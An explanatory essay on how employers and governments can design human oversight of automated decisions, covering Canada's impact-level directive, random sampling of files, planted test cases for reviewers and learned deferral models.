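Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions that could do more harm. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist or replace officials' judgement. A department answers a questionnaire about the system and its effects, and the answers determine which of four levels the system falls under. Software may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, where the effects are moderate at most and usually reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

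The directive does not bind private firms, but an employer could copy the idea. Rejecting someone for a shop job might belong at a lower level and dismissing an employee at a higher one. The recruiter could then switch between summaries and rankings without necessarily changing the level, because the effect on the applicant would be much the same.

This design depends on an honest assessment, but the department assesses its own system. Safeguards can also lower the impact score, and possibly the impact level, before anyone knows whether they work. The department may assess a general-purpose assistant as a drafting tool and later find staff using it to choose between applicants. The directive requires a new assessment when a system's functions or scope change, but the department may not notice when staff change their prompts.

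The level reflects how risky officials expect a system to be. It cannot show how many mistakes the people overseeing the system correct, so a department would have to measure that separately.

### A fixed minimum with random sampling

A firm could review every case above a certain level of harm, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample would reach people who never complain, and the firm could use it to estimate its overall error rate. If a fault affects a share *q* of decisions, the number of files *n* needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected case is:

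*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), or roughly 3/*q*

| Share of decisions affected | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A retailer that rejects 10,000 people a year could manage to check 299 files, and these would probably include at least one with a fault that affects one rejection in a hundred. Finding a fault that affects one in a thousand would take ten times as many files. The table's figures also depend on the reviewer recognising every fault she sees. If she notices only 30 per cent of them, she needs almost 1,000 files to have the same chance of finding the more common fault.

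With an assistant, the retailer would have to sample each recruiter's work. Suppose one of its 20 recruiters writes a prompt that wrongly rejects a fifth of her 500 applicants. A random sample of 300 from the 10,000 rejections would include about 15 of hers, with perhaps three mistakes, which would be easy to dismiss as bad luck. Checking 30 files from every recruiter would take 600 reviews but would find about six mistakes among hers.

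Recent evidence for rechecking is encouraging but indirect. When New York's state auditors repeated the city's check of employers, they found far more potential violations than the city had, but they did not examine decisions about individual applicants. If a retailer rechecked a sample of decisions, the exercise would be of little use if the second reviewer read only the assistant's summaries. The reviewer would need the original CVs and ideally would not know the first result.

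To help people outside the sample, a rule would also need to make the firm search for other rejections affected by the same prompt.

### Planted test cases and change rates

Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An employer could similarly test its reviewers by adding fictional applications whose correct outcome it already knows, then removing them before anyone schedules an interview. Applications with a planted mistake show what share of errors reviewers correct, and those without one show how often reviewers change a correct decision.

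This method works for all four uses of the assistant. The retailer could remove an important qualification from a summary, or put an excellent applicant near the bottom of a ranking, and see whether the recruiter notices. A change rate can't be measured when the assistant only summarises, because there is no proposed decision for the reviewer to change.

The 2025 experiments by the University of Washington and the Joint Research Centre show that an employer can detect reliance on software by controlling what reviewers see. Neither experiment examined whether regular testing at work makes reviewers better.

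The measurements are also imprecise when the test is small. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 13 percentage points. Planting many more errors could distort the result, since people look harder when they expect to find something. The test also covers only the kinds of mistakes the employer has thought of.

The rate at which reviewers change decisions is easier to collect and useful for spotting sudden shifts. If a recruiter disagreed with the assistant on 12 per cent of applicants in March and 1 per cent in June, the employer should find out why, since the assistant may have improved or the recruiter may have stopped checking its work. The employer should not set a target rate, because reviewers could meet it by reversing a few decisions at random.

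### Software that learns when to defer

The last design replaces the fixed trigger with a model that learns which cases to give to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, and David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed an influential version in 2018. It uses an estimate of how well the reviewer would do as well as the software's uncertainty, whereas a referral range uses only the uncertainty, as if reviewers were equally good at every kind of case.

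For a case *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the software is right and *h*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer is right. Let *c* be the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. The software should defer when:

*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) > *c*

Suppose *c* is 0.05. On one loan application, the software and the underwriter each have a 55 per cent chance of being right. The case is very doubtful, but sending it to her would gain nothing. On another, the applicant's records conflict, so the software has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but the underwriter can phone the credit agency and has a 95 per cent chance. The gain of 35 percentage points easily justifies the review.

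A deferral model fits the contrast between the car loan and trade credit experiments better than a simple rule that refers difficult cases, because a well-trained one would refer only those where a person is likely to help.

Giving each decision to either a person or the model, whichever is likely to make it better, may be wiser than combining the two. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, cites a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did significantly worse overall than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combinations lost accuracy when the AI was better than the people and gained when it was not, so a firm that buys a better model may need to change which cases it reviews.

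To train such a system, the firm needs many cases that both the software and a person have answered, and it needs to know which answer was right. The firm can find this out for people it would normally reject only by accepting a few of them at random, which costs money.

Much of the research avoids this difficulty by using standard datasets and simulated reviewers, so its results may not carry over to tired employees with their own habits. Neither the car lender's experiment nor the one on trade credit tested a trained deferral rule. With a general assistant, an update or a new prompt can also change *m*(*x*) suddenly, and a deferral rule based on the old estimates would keep sending reviewers the wrong cases.

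A regulator would also find learned deferral, in which a model is trained to choose which cases go to a person, harder to check than a published score range, and an applicant could not predict whether a person would see her file. If the model rates the software's refusal as reliable as the underwriter's judgement, it will not refer her file to the underwriter. She would still need a separate right to request human review.
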